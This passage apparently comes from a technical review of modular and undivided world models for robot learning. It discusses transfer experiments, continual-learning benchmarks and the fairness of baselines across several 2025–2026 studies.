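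If $u$ could carry unlimited information, it might encode the angle of every joint, and the background module would then depend on one particular robot. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the distance between the distribution of $u$ and a standard Gaussian, which limits how much detail $u$ carries. Without this penalty, training was unstable and transfer was usually worse. With a penalty 100 times stronger than the one they chose, $u$ carried too little information for fast running. These tests are good evidence that the amount of information $u$ can carry matters for reuse.

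### When a new robot can use the old background

Zhang and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for reusing a frozen background module with a new robot. If the new robot's interface signals have the same distribution as the old robot's after comparable histories, the module predicts the same distribution of background changes. The proof is short because the same function gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

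The hardest part to satisfy is "after comparable histories". Suppose the old arm's signal is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, and both are equally common. If the new arm learns the opposite code, its signals have the same overall distribution, but the frozen module moves every object the wrong way. The Gaussian penalty can't prevent this, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a practical aid and not a guarantee.

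They also insert a small correction network between the interface and the background:

$$\tilde u=u+\mathrm{MLP}(u).$$

The network outputs zero at first, so the new robot starts with the uncorrected signal. In the example, the network could learn to output $-2u$, which would reverse the code.

For transfer, the new model reuses the earlier model's image encoder, decoder and background module. The core of the background module stays frozen, but its output layers can still adapt. The agent module, interface network and reward predictor are trained from scratch. The robot practises the new task for 500,000 steps, so the experiments measure learning speed rather than zero-shot transfer.

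### Transfer between walking, running and hopping

The tests use four tasks with simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that walks in one task and runs in another, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper. The table gives the total reward per episode after 500,000 steps on the target task.

| Source of the background module | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
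| Walker Walk | – | 746 ± 4 | 722 ± 78 | 321 ± 100 |
| Walker Run | 940 ± 9 | – | 566 ± 112 | 97 ± 88 |
| Cheetah Run | 780 ± 37 | 318 ± 23 | – | 249 ± 69 |
| Hopper Hop | 653 ± 124 | 309 ± 22 | 598 ± 99 | – |
| None: DreamerV3 from scratch | 958 ± 12 | 636 ± 113 | 821 ± 56 | 281 ± 42 |
| None: TD-MPC2 from scratch | 952 ± 10 | 662 ± 20 | 455 ± 58 | 194 ± 20 |

BRICKS-WM reached 746 on Walker Run with a background module from Walker Walk, clearly more than either undivided model. With a module from Cheetah Run, it reached only 318 on the same task, about half what the undivided models achieved with no earlier training. Only two of the twelve transfers beat both undivided models, and the lead on Hopper Hop is small compared with the variation between runs.

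The walker's two modules also transferred differently. The one from walking led to a score of 321 on Hopper Hop and the one from running led to 97, although both were trained with the same body and floor. The modules may have adapted to different signals, since a running body moves the camera more. This would fit the condition for reuse, but it also means that a module can depend on the old task even when the surroundings are the same.

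The best transfer result, from Walker Walk to Walker Run, is a weak test of the main idea because both tasks use the same body, so even an undivided model trained on walking could keep all of its dynamics. Zhang and colleagues didn't pretrain an undivided model on walking and then transfer it to running. BRICKS-WM therefore had experience that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 lacked, and its gain could come from pretraining alone.

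One of their own controls supports this suspicion. They repeated four transfers, keeping the inherited encoder and decoder but resetting the core of the background dynamics, so the model had to relearn it.

| Transfer | 100,000 steps: frozen / reset | 500,000 steps: frozen / reset |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk to Walker Run | 247 / 221 | 746 / 742 |
| Walker Walk to Cheetah Run | 465 / 316 | 722 / 689 |
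| Walker Walk to Hopper Hop | 0 / 21 | 321 / 167 |
| Walker Run to Walker Walk | 750 / 661 | 940 / 951 |

On Walker Run, the reused dynamics account for 4 points of the lead, which is 84 points over TD-MPC2 and 110 over DreamerV3. The rest must come from the inherited vision or from other features of the design. Frozen dynamics helped early in training in three of the four transfers. The final difference on Hopper Hop is large, but it is uncertain because the reset model's scores on that task varied by ±215 between runs.

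The tasks also leave little for the background module to learn. They contain a floor but no objects to move, so the module mainly predicts how the scenery shifts as the camera follows the body. The agent module has to model the contact between foot and floor, which determines whether the walker falls, because it receives no signal from the background module. But the agent module is learned from scratch in every transfer. A test closer to the storage room example would freeze a module that had learned how locks work and reuse it on a robot with a different arm.

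### Changing the interface signal by hand

Zhang and colleagues also checked what the interface controls. They had a model trained on Cheetah Run imagine future images, but replaced the interface signal with one in which a single number followed a sine wave. In the example they show, the floor moved up and down but not sideways.

They disturbed each of the four numbers in turn for 50 imagined steps in five new episodes, and counted a pixel as changed if its colour shifted by more than a small threshold. Between 16% and 17% of background pixels changed, compared with 3% to 4% of foreground pixels.

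The design guarantees much of this result, because the signal feeds only into the background module. The test confirms that the module responds to the signal, which it might have learned to ignore. It doesn't show that each number in the signal has its own meaning, because all four numbers changed a similar share of the background, and the example of the floor moving comes from only one of them.

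### What a fair comparison needs

The missing baseline in the BRICKS-WM experiments points to a more general design. To find out whether modularity makes earlier training more useful, researchers need four scores on the later task. Let $R$ be the score after a fixed amount of practice, with "mod" for the modular model, "und" for the undivided one, "pre" for pretraining on earlier tasks and "new" for a fresh start. The benefit of modularity for reuse is then

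$$\big(R^{\text{mod}}_{\text{pre}}-R^{\text{mod}}_{\text{new}}\big)-\big(R^{\text{und}}_{\text{pre}}-R^{\text{und}}_{\text{new}}\big).$$

For Walker Run, the published tables contain $R^{\text{mod}}_{\text{pre}}$ (746) and $R^{\text{und}}_{\text{new}}$ (636 or 662) but not the other two scores. If training on walking raised TD-MPC2's score by 84 points, from 662 to 746, BRICKS-WM would no longer lead. An increase of that size is plausible, since pretraining doubled TD-MPC2's score on new tasks in Hansen and colleagues' tests. *Back to the Features* (2025) also reports that an undivided video world model did better on three planning tasks when its predictor was pretrained at large scale than when it was trained from scratch.

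A pretrained baseline is informative only if both models have the same data, including labels, demonstrations and videos, and the same number of environment steps. If the modular model receives object names and the undivided model doesn't, the comparison also tests the value of those names.

The models should also have similar capacity, because a transition model with twelve networks may beat a model with one network simply by having more parameters. Researchers can enlarge the single-network model to match. They should also report the computation each model uses, since extra parameters and extra computation are separate advantages.

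Finally, the later task has to recombine things the model already knows. If the storage robot must handle a new kind of object, a model can do well by learning quickly, without reusing much. It can also do well on a task that is nearly the same as an earlier one by remembering the earlier task as a whole. A better test would teach the robot to drag squares in one job and to work around locked triangles in another, then ask it to work around locked squares.

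Control experiments should be scored on task success, because better predictions may not change what the agent achieves. In *Explorations in Dynamics Decomposition for Multi-Task RL*, Giridhar, Georgiev and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's single dynamics network with several, each receiving only some of the action's dimensions. The prediction loss fell from 3.22 to 1.84 for a walking body and from 6.01 to 1.21 for a humanoid, but the rewards stayed much the same.

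### The Oxford benchmark

In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson, Lei and Posner at the University of Oxford designed a benchmark around recombination. They argue that every new task in earlier benchmarks contains something unfamiliar, so those benchmarks mix the ability to learn new things fast with the ability to reuse old knowledge. They assume that a small set of recurring mechanisms explains much of what a robot encounters, an idea Lei and Posner also develop in a proposal for mechanistic world models.

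They built six sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks, each ending with a task that combines the earlier ones.

| What the final task recombines | Earlier tasks, in order | Final task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reach within three different planes | Reach in all three dimensions |
| Actions | Pick up a cube; place a cube | Pick up the cube and place it |
| Perception | Move a cube from a red bin to a blue one; from yellow to blue; from red to purple | Move it from yellow to purple |
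| Perception | Pick and place a red block; a blue block | Stack the two blocks |
| Both | Pick and place a cube; open a drawer | Open the drawer and put the cube inside |
| Both | Pick and place a cube; close a box | Put the cube in the box and close it |

Stacking combines two earlier tasks, but it also requires one block to rest on another, which neither task involves. Zhou and colleagues at Oxford acknowledge that a combined task may contain interactions that its parts do not.

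The researchers train each model's shared backbone, which encodes images and predicts latent states, continuously across tasks. At the start of each new task, they replace the heads, which predict rewards and choose actions, with new ones and store the old heads for later tests.

They report two measures on a scale where 0 is failure and 100 is the performance of a scripted expert. *Forgetting*, which they call backward transfer, is how much performance on earlier tasks drops after later training. *Forward transfer* is how much faster the model learns the final task than it would from scratch.

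### How undivided models handle the sequences

The benchmark first pairs DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with four ways of updating the backbone. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and causes the most forgetting. Experience replay mixes in 5% of the data from each earlier task, which roughly halves forgetting and gives the best forward transfer. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, but it leaves the model slower at the final task than one trained from scratch. PackNet freezes part of the network after each task and lets later tasks use the frozen part. This nearly eliminates forgetting and keeps forward transfer competitive, but leaves fewer free parameters for each new task.

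The next table averages over these four methods. Each cell gives forgetting, then forward transfer.

| Model | Actions | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 5.9 / 21.6 | 11.8 / 24.5 | 30.1 / 15.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 32.2 / 16.8 | 57.8 / −1.9 | 68.7 / 1.5 |

DreamerV3 forgot far less than TD-MPC2, and its forward transfer held up when the objects looked different, whereas TD-MPC2's disappeared. The Oxford researchers attribute the difference to DreamerV3's decoder, which makes the latent state describe the whole scene. Two undivided models can therefore differ greatly in how much they reuse, so the choice of baseline matters.

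### Adding experts and freezing the old ones

The modular model in the benchmark is an adaptation of the model that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic World Model*, built for bodies that make and break contact with the ground. Its transition model is a *mixture of experts*, a set of networks whose outputs it combines:

$$\hat z_{t+1}-z_t=w_{t,1}v_1(z_t,a_t)+\dots+w_{t,K}v_K(z_t,a_t).$$

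Each expert $v_k$ outputs a proposed change to the latent state $z_t$. A router computes each expert's weight $w_{t,k}$, and the weights sum to 1. To stop the experts from duplicating one another, the model removes from each expert's output any component along the earlier experts' outputs.

On 30 control tasks learned together, this model averaged 0.531 and TD-MPC2 averaged 0.430. Li and colleagues also tested humanoid controllers, without further training, in a second simulator with stiffer contacts. The success rate was 12% with a single network, 24% with an ordinary mixture and 88% with the mixture that removes duplication. Using several experts helped only modestly until training forced them to differ, which fits the earlier finding that modules often fail to specialise by themselves. Even then, Li and colleagues say that single experts don't correspond to single physical events such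 as a step with the left foot.

The Oxford version learns tasks one after another. Each new task adds three experts, while those from earlier tasks stay frozen. A router can use all the experts.

To isolate the effect of the experts, the researchers pretrained the image encoder on expert demonstrations of every task in the benchmark, including the final ones, and then froze it. They gave TD-MPC2 the same encoder. The results below are averages over the six sequences.

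| With the pretrained, frozen encoder | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Modular model | 3.85 | 36.18 |
| TD-MPC2 with ordinary fine-tuning | 34.97 | 38.11 |

The modular model forgot about a ninth as much as TD-MPC2 and learned the final task about as fast. Without the special encoder, it did no better than TD-MPC2 on either measure.

A frozen expert is useful only if its inputs keep their meaning. If the encoder stores a square's position in one latent variable during the first task and in another during the second, the first task's expert will apply the right rule for dragging to the wrong numbers. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but the encoder would first have to be trained on demonstrations of all future tasks, which a real robot can't have. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* suggests using general pretrained image features instead,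 such as those in DINO-WM, but leaves testing this to future work.

The low forgetting may also be due more to freezing than to modularity. With the encoder and the old experts fixed, later training can do little damage. PackNet achieves a similar effect inside an undivided network, so the natural baseline is TD-MPC2 with PackNet and the same frozen encoder. The main comparison instead uses ordinary fine-tuning, the method that forgets most. The modular model does have a practical advantage over PackNet, since it gains capacity with each task while PackNet runs out.

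The modular model's growing capacity, which reaches twelve experts after four tasks, is a further complication. The Oxford researchers state that they tested one size per model and did not control for the number of parameters or the amount of computation. Extra capacity could help the modular model avoid overwriting old knowledge. It also makes the forward-transfer result less impressive, because the model had more networks to draw on and still learned the combined task no faster.

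### Whether the old experts do the work

The designers knew which tasks shared components, so they could check whether the router reused the right experts. It did in three of the six sequences. For example, moving a cube from the red bin to the purple bin shares the red bin with the first task in its sequence and no bin with the second. During training on this task, the router raised the weight on the first task's experts to 1.20 times its earlier value and lowered the weight on the second's to 0.57 times its earlier value.

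In the other three sequences, the expected pattern didn't appear in the final task. All three require different skills at different moments, such as opening a drawer and then placing a cube. The Oxford router assigns one fixed set of weights to each task, so it can't switch experts halfway through. In Li and colleagues' original model, the weights depend on the current state and action, so they could change mid-task. The failure may therefore come from the Oxford router rather than from modular dynamics in general.

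The researchers also removed experts after training on the final task, because weights alone are not proof that an expert matters. With only the old experts, performance on the coloured bins stayed close to the full model's, and the robot kept a substantial part of its reward on the reaching and drawer tasks. With only the new experts, performance was poor. Giving all experts equal weight also worked much worse than using the learned weights.

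The trained model thus relies on its old experts, even on the drawer task, where the weights had not shown the expected pattern. But the new experts were trained with the old ones available and did not need to duplicate their functions, so their failure alone is unsurprising. A model trained from the start without the old experts might have learned the task just as well. Forward transfer is better evidence on whether reuse speeds up learning, and there the modular and undivided models were nearly equal.

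### Parts learned from images

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest case of transfer to more objects. Its model, FIOC-WM, separates each object's own motion from its interactions. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane trained agents in scenes with three objects and kept the world model fixed for tests with six and eight. The table shows success rates in per cent. EIT is an agent that represents objects separately but has no world model.

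| Objects | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 93 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| 6 | 81 | 77 | 62 | 54 |
| 8 | 70 | 62 | 53 | 44 |

The undivided models had learned the original task slightly better, so weaker initial learning doesn't explain their decline. EIT declined much less than them, although it has no dynamics to separate. This suggests that representing objects separately accounts for a large part of the advantage, and that the world model and the policy account for the rest.

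The policy is also divided into two levels. The upper level chooses which objects should interact next, such as the gripper and a kettle, and the lower level carries out the interaction. In household tasks with new combinations of properties, removing the upper level reduced success from 70% to 42%, a larger drop than any change to the world model's structure caused. The separated dynamics therefore can't be credited with the whole gain in a comparison of complete systems.

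FIOC-WM also had better data. In all but the simplest environment, its world model learned from 2,000 episodes collected by trained DreamerV3 policies. When the data came from random actions instead, success on the new combinations fell to 48%. Its pretrained image features seem to matter less. With the same features, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still scored 3 to 12 percentage points lower than FIOC-WM on three of the original tasks, but this comparison didn't include transfer.

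### Parts named by language

A model called WM3C comes closer to a fair comparison, because its undivided rival had the same earlier tasks. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each task by a verb and an object, such as "open" and "drawer". Each word controls its own block of the latent state:

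$$c_{i,t}\sim p(c_{i,t}\mid l_i,\,s_{t-1},\,a_{t-1}).$$

Here $l_i$ is one of the words, $c_i$ is its block and $s_{t-1}$ is the whole previous state. Each block receives only its own word, but the blocks can influence one another over time through the previous state. Wang and Huang prove that training can recover a block, up to a one-to-one transformation, if its word takes enough different values and several technical conditions hold. A two-dimensional block needs at least three values, such as three different verbs.

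WM3C and DreamerV3 were trained on the same 18 robot-arm tasks for 5 million steps, then practised nine new tasks for 250,000 steps. Seven of the new tasks recombine familiar words. For example, the robot had closed windows and opened drawers, and now had to open a window. DreamerV3 could adjust all its parameters, while WM3C kept its image encoder and predictors frozen and adjusted mainly its dynamics and policy. On the seven recombined tasks, the versions of WM3C reached higher success rates than DreamerV3, most consistently the version with a stronger image encoder. Results were mixed on the two tasks with an unfamiliar word.

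The experiment compares WM3C with DreamerV3, a pretrained baseline with an undivided model, after equal practice on tasks that recombine known parts. Wang and Huang chose the model sizes to offset the parameters that their additions require. But only WM3C received the verb and the object as separate inputs, along with a learned code for each task. DreamerV3 had also made little progress on some of the original tasks, such as closing a box, so it began the new ones with a weaker model. WM3C's gain could come from the separated blocks, the words or the better start.

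In an ablation, Wang and Huang removed both the masks that limit which latent variables each predictor uses and the training objective that ties each block to its own word. The model then learned more slowly, and the slowdown was greater with 18 tasks than with five. Both versions had the same words, so encouraging separation seems to provide a benefit that the words alone do not. However, the ablation measured learning on the original tasks, not on the new combinations. A more direct test of reuse would be to give DreamerV3 the same words and task codes, train it until it matched WM3C on the original 18 tasks, and then move both models to the new combinations.

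## Observations of large models trained without a built-in separation

WM3C, BRICKS-WM and the other separated models depend on someone choosing the right parts, and training can't easily undo a wrong choice. For example, FIOC-WM's additive formula can't express the lock rule.

The opposing view is that engineers should let the division emerge from training. If one large network learns from enough environments and goals, memorising each one takes more capacity than learning the rules they share. No single goal then determines what the network keeps, so training does not push it to drop the lock rule when a task involves only triangles. Networks without a built-in division have learned reusable parts this way in synthetic tests. V-JEPA 2-AC, which has no separate parts for dynamics and semantics, has controlled robot arms to pick up objects in laboratories that were new to it. If this works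 in general, building in a division adds little and risks introducing a designer's mistake.

### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well at enough goals has learned the environment's transitions, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. The environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and the agent can observe every state and get from any one to any other.

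A goal is a list of up to $n$ things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible agent: on every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

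The recovery procedure estimates how often an action works from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose the storage robot's gripper sometimes slips, so that a drag moves an unlocked square only 70% of the time. A researcher asks the robot to try the drag ten times, returning to the same starting state before each attempt. The robot can choose between two goals: to have the square move at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent pursues that goal. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The researcher can see the switch in the robot's actions and infer from this alone that the drag works between about 64% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on $\delta$.

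For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 100, the bound on the error for this drag is about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must know the drag about as well if the goals have a depth of 1,000. If a transition has only a 1% chance, however, the first agent's error can be 1.5 percentage points, so it may not know that the transition exists. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy determines nothing about the transition probabilities.

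They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem supports the rival view in one respect, because no undivided agent can become this capable without learning the dynamics. But it assumes the agent is already capable, and doesn't show that varied training will produce such an agent. It also doesn't imply that the agent plans with the dynamics or stores them in a separate part. The same weights may encode the dynamics, the goals and the appearance of the room. Extracting each transition takes a new series of bets, so inspecting a robot this way would be very slow even in the simplified storage room, which has 400,000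 combinations of arrangement and action.

The result also covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge. If two variables change together, the transition probabilities may not determine which one influences the other. An agent can plan for any goal in the original environment without knowing the direction of influence, but it needs that knowledge to cope when someone changes how one of the variables behaves.

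### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict almost perfectly and still be hard to reuse. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence recorded the positions of a sun and its planets in 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' weak pull on one another. The transformer predicted each position by choosing one of 7,000 bins for each coordinate. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

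Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and the sun as $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the transformer had learned something like this law, it should have needed few examples to predict forces. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

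They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

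In another test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets and fine-tuned the transformer separately on each. Each dataset labelled orbits with a different linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. They trained networks on lists of moves, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but its board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the distinctions it needed to predict moves and lost others. Across several types of network, those that tracked the true board more closely also learned new tasks about the board better.

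The orbit experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction on a large dataset doesn't guarantee transfer. It is weaker evidence against large undivided models in general, because the data contained no actions and only one kind of motion. The force test may also have been unfair to the transformer, because force depends on a planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own orbit. The transformer therefore had little information about mass, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. But this doesn't explain why so many of the formulas ignored distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

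Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the trained network of Vafa and colleagues, a linear decoder recovered bin positions with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. Their transformers then predicted orbits better than versions with bins.

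These transformers represented different things depending on how many past positions they received. The table shows how well a linear decoder recovered two kinds of quantity from their internal activity.

| Past positions | Forces ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of the planet's positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did, but given only two positions it had to compute the planet's acceleration. Its predictions were more accurate with the long history, so a researcher selecting for the lowest error would have rejected the model that represented forces best.

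A network without separate parts can therefore avoid this failure. But Liu and colleagues chose the restriction that fixed it knowing that predicting motion with Newton's law takes only two recent positions, so their result isn't evidence that data alone would have been enough. They also simplified the problem to one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Their decoders show that the forces are present in the network, but not that it would use them in a new task.

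### When the training data come from experts

Recordings of robots do include actions, but the actions often come from an expert pursuing a single goal. *AnyGoal* explains how a model can fit such data perfectly and learn nothing about actions. If the expert always takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, and $T$ is the true transition rule, the model

$$\hat T(s,a)=T(s,\pi(s))$$

predicts every recorded transition correctly while ignoring the action $a$ that it receives. Suppose the storage robot's recordings only ever show blue squares being dragged to the left. A model could learn that blue squares move left, and would then predict the same movement when a planner considers dragging one to the right.

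In the benchmark, each model is trained on expert data from one of four tasks, then tested on that task and on variants whose goals require unusual combinations of familiar states and actions. The table shows planning success in per cent. The sensorimotor model has almost the same design as LeWM, but it is also trained to infer the action from successive latent states. The last column is for a predictor like LeWM's that receives the true positions and angles instead of images.

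| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move between two rooms (original)** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow a set route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Push-T (original)** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Lay the block across the target | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Push the block away from the target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
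| **Insert a peg (original)** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| Move around the box, avoiding the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| Pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| **Move a cube (original)** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Move only the gripper | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Grip the cube diagonally | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

Avoiding the block in Push-T takes only ordinary movement, and the predictor given the true state always succeeded. LeWM and DINO-WM mostly failed, so at least part of their problem was how they represented unfamiliar images. When the new goal involved handling an object, the predictor given the true state also did worse than on the original task, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem.

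The sensorimotor model did about as well as before on all four variants that don't involve handling an object. It has no built-in separation either, so a different training objective seems to prevent some of the failures. However, its success rate fell by 21 to 53 percentage points on the variants with contact.

*AnyGoal* found that predictions in Push-T changed little when the actions changed. This also happened in the other three environments, in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing. A small change in the prediction may be correct, so this is only indirect evidence of a shortcut.

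Some of the new tasks may be harder to plan. The comparison doesn't include a planner with a perfect simulator, which would show how much of each drop comes from the model. Each model learned from a single task, so the results don't test whether varied training can replace built-in structure. They do show why adding similar recordings may not help.

*AnyGoal* proves that, under certain conditions, varied training only needs to cover combinations of the few variables that each part of the next state depends on, rather than every combination of all the variables. The shared table for the simplified storage room relied on the same idea. The model still has to learn which variables matter, and expert recordings may not contain enough information for that. A correct built-in separation would provide this information, but the benchmark doesn't test a model that has one.

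### Learning a new environment from recent experience

Researchers can isolate the effect of variety by holding the amount of data constant and changing the number of environments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context and Diversity Matter* for *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts its predictions to recent observations without changing its weights. TabWM also adapted to new databases through in-context learning.

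They distinguish two ways to adapt. In *environment recognition*, the model works out which of its training environments it is in and applies what it learned there. If the environment is new, some error remains however long the model observes it, because even the closest training environment is different. In *environment learning*, the model infers the rules from the recent observations themselves. Wang and colleagues show that the error of environment learning is then at most proportional to

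$$\sqrt{\frac{|O|\,|S|\,|A|}{T}},$$

where $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and $T$ is the number of steps observed. This error can shrink towards zero, but the bound assumes no similarity between states. For the simplified storage room, it guarantees nothing until the robot has taken more than 40 billion steps. A practical model has to learn more efficiently, by using regularities that the environments share.

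In the first experiment, models predicted the movement of a cart with a pole on top, while gravity, the two masses and the pole's length varied between environments. A model trained on four environments adapted well to those four but poorly to new ones. A model trained on 8,000 environments with widely varying properties did best on new ones, though it needed more than ten steps of observation to overtake the first. A model trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 from the wide range. An early version of the four-environment model generalised better than the final one, so long training could also reduce generalisation.

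The second experiment used images from simulated mazes. Every training set had 320 million frames, drawn from either 128 or 32,000 mazes in recordings of 100 or 10,000 frames. L2World is the researchers' own model, designed to use long histories. The scores measure the accuracy of the predicted next image in decibels, and an increase of three decibels halves the squared error.

| Model and training data | Familiar mazes, 10,000 steps observed | New mazes, 1 step | New mazes, 100 steps | New mazes, 10,000 steps |
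|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World, 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 25.1 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| L2World, 128 mazes, long recordings | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| L2World, 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 20.5 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| DreamerV3, 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 21.9 | 16.8 | 21.4 | 22.1 |

With long recordings, training on more mazes halved L2World's error in new mazes and made it only slightly less accurate in familiar ones. Short recordings removed most of this benefit because they gave the model little opportunity to learn to use a long history. When Wang and colleagues shuffled some of the observations in the history, performance fell more for the model trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128. This suggests that the model trained on 32,000 mazes was learning about the current maze and not just recognising a similar one.

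In training, L2World learned to roughly separate general knowledge from facts about the current environment, although it has no module designed for those facts. Its weights hold what the mazes have in common, and its memory holds what is particular to the current one. But much of what a model learns about a new maze is its layout and decoration rather than its dynamics, so the cart experiment is better evidence that a model can adapt its dynamics. Both experiments measured only predictions, not whether an agent could use them to reach a new goal.

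### Large video models on unseen tasks

Video generators have learned from far more varied data than any of these models. A *world action model* connects such a generator to a network that uses the generator's internal features to choose a robot's actions. If the robot fails at an unseen task, the fault may lie in the imagined video or in the choice of actions. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish between the two.

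Zhao and colleagues trained an *inverse dynamics model*, AoE, on 9,637 hours of robot recordings that did not include the test tasks, then froze it. The model takes two images and infers the action that leads from one to the other. They first gave it real recordings of the test tasks and had a simulated robot carry out the actions it inferred. They then replaced the recordings with videos from Cosmos and WAN2.2, two large video models that they had trained further on related tasks. Each video model received the first image and a written instruction. Since AoE was the same in both cases, any difference in the robot's performance came from the videos.

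The table shows success rates in per cent on Libero and on RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. The last two rows are for video models trained with an additional loss.

| Source of the actions | Libero | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AoE with real recordings | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| AoE with Cosmos videos | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
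| AoE with WAN2.2 videos | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| AoE with Cosmos videos, additional loss | 51.7 | 57.7 | 36.4 |
| AoE with WAN2.2 videos, additional loss | 47.0 | 59.6 | 40.4 |

AoE lost some accuracy on Libero even with real recordings, but far less than it lost on generated videos. Even with 50 attempts at each Libero task, the models succeeded at least once only about 5% of the time. The generated grippers looked flat or had fingers in impossible positions, and some videos contradicted the real scene. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had used their capacity on the background.

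During training, the additional loss runs each generated image through AoE and penalises the video model if the inferred action differs from the recorded one, or from what AoE infers from the real image. On Libero, success on test tasks that remained unseen rose from almost zero to about half. The video models therefore did much better without separate parts, once the training objective gave more weight to the few pixels that determine the robot's action.

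AoE both provided the training signal and scored the results, so the video models may have learned to produce images that suit AoE in particular. But the loss also improved full world action models, which choose actions without AoE. On altered Libero scenes, it raised the success rates of two such models, LingBot-VA from 35.1% to 47.2% and FastWAM from 51.5% to 55.9%.

The test can't show whether the video models had learned the wrong dynamics, because their input was an instruction rather than an action. They had to generate both the robot's actions and the results of those actions, so a bad video of an unseen task could come from an error in either.

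The improvement also relied on AoE, a separately trained model of how actions relate to images, so it is not a pure case of an undivided model learning from varied data. AoE's success rate with real recordings of unseen tasks rose from 1.7% to 57.0% as its training data grew from 500 to 9,500 hours. But its success also depended on a division its designers had made. AoE describes the gripper's movement as the camera sees it, and a fixed calculation converts this into the robot's own coordinates. A version trained to predict those coordinates directly reached a lower training loss but never succeeded in a test on unseen tasks, where the camera-based version succeeded 29.2% of the time. With ten demonstrations, the rates rose only to 2.3% and 37.8% respectively.

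## Evidence on interpretability

Zhao and colleagues could trace their robot's failures to the generated videos because a separate, frozen model, AoE, inferred the actions. Advocates of separated world models hope people will be able to inspect the dynamics in a similar way. But "interpretable" can mean at least three things, and most experiments test only one or two.

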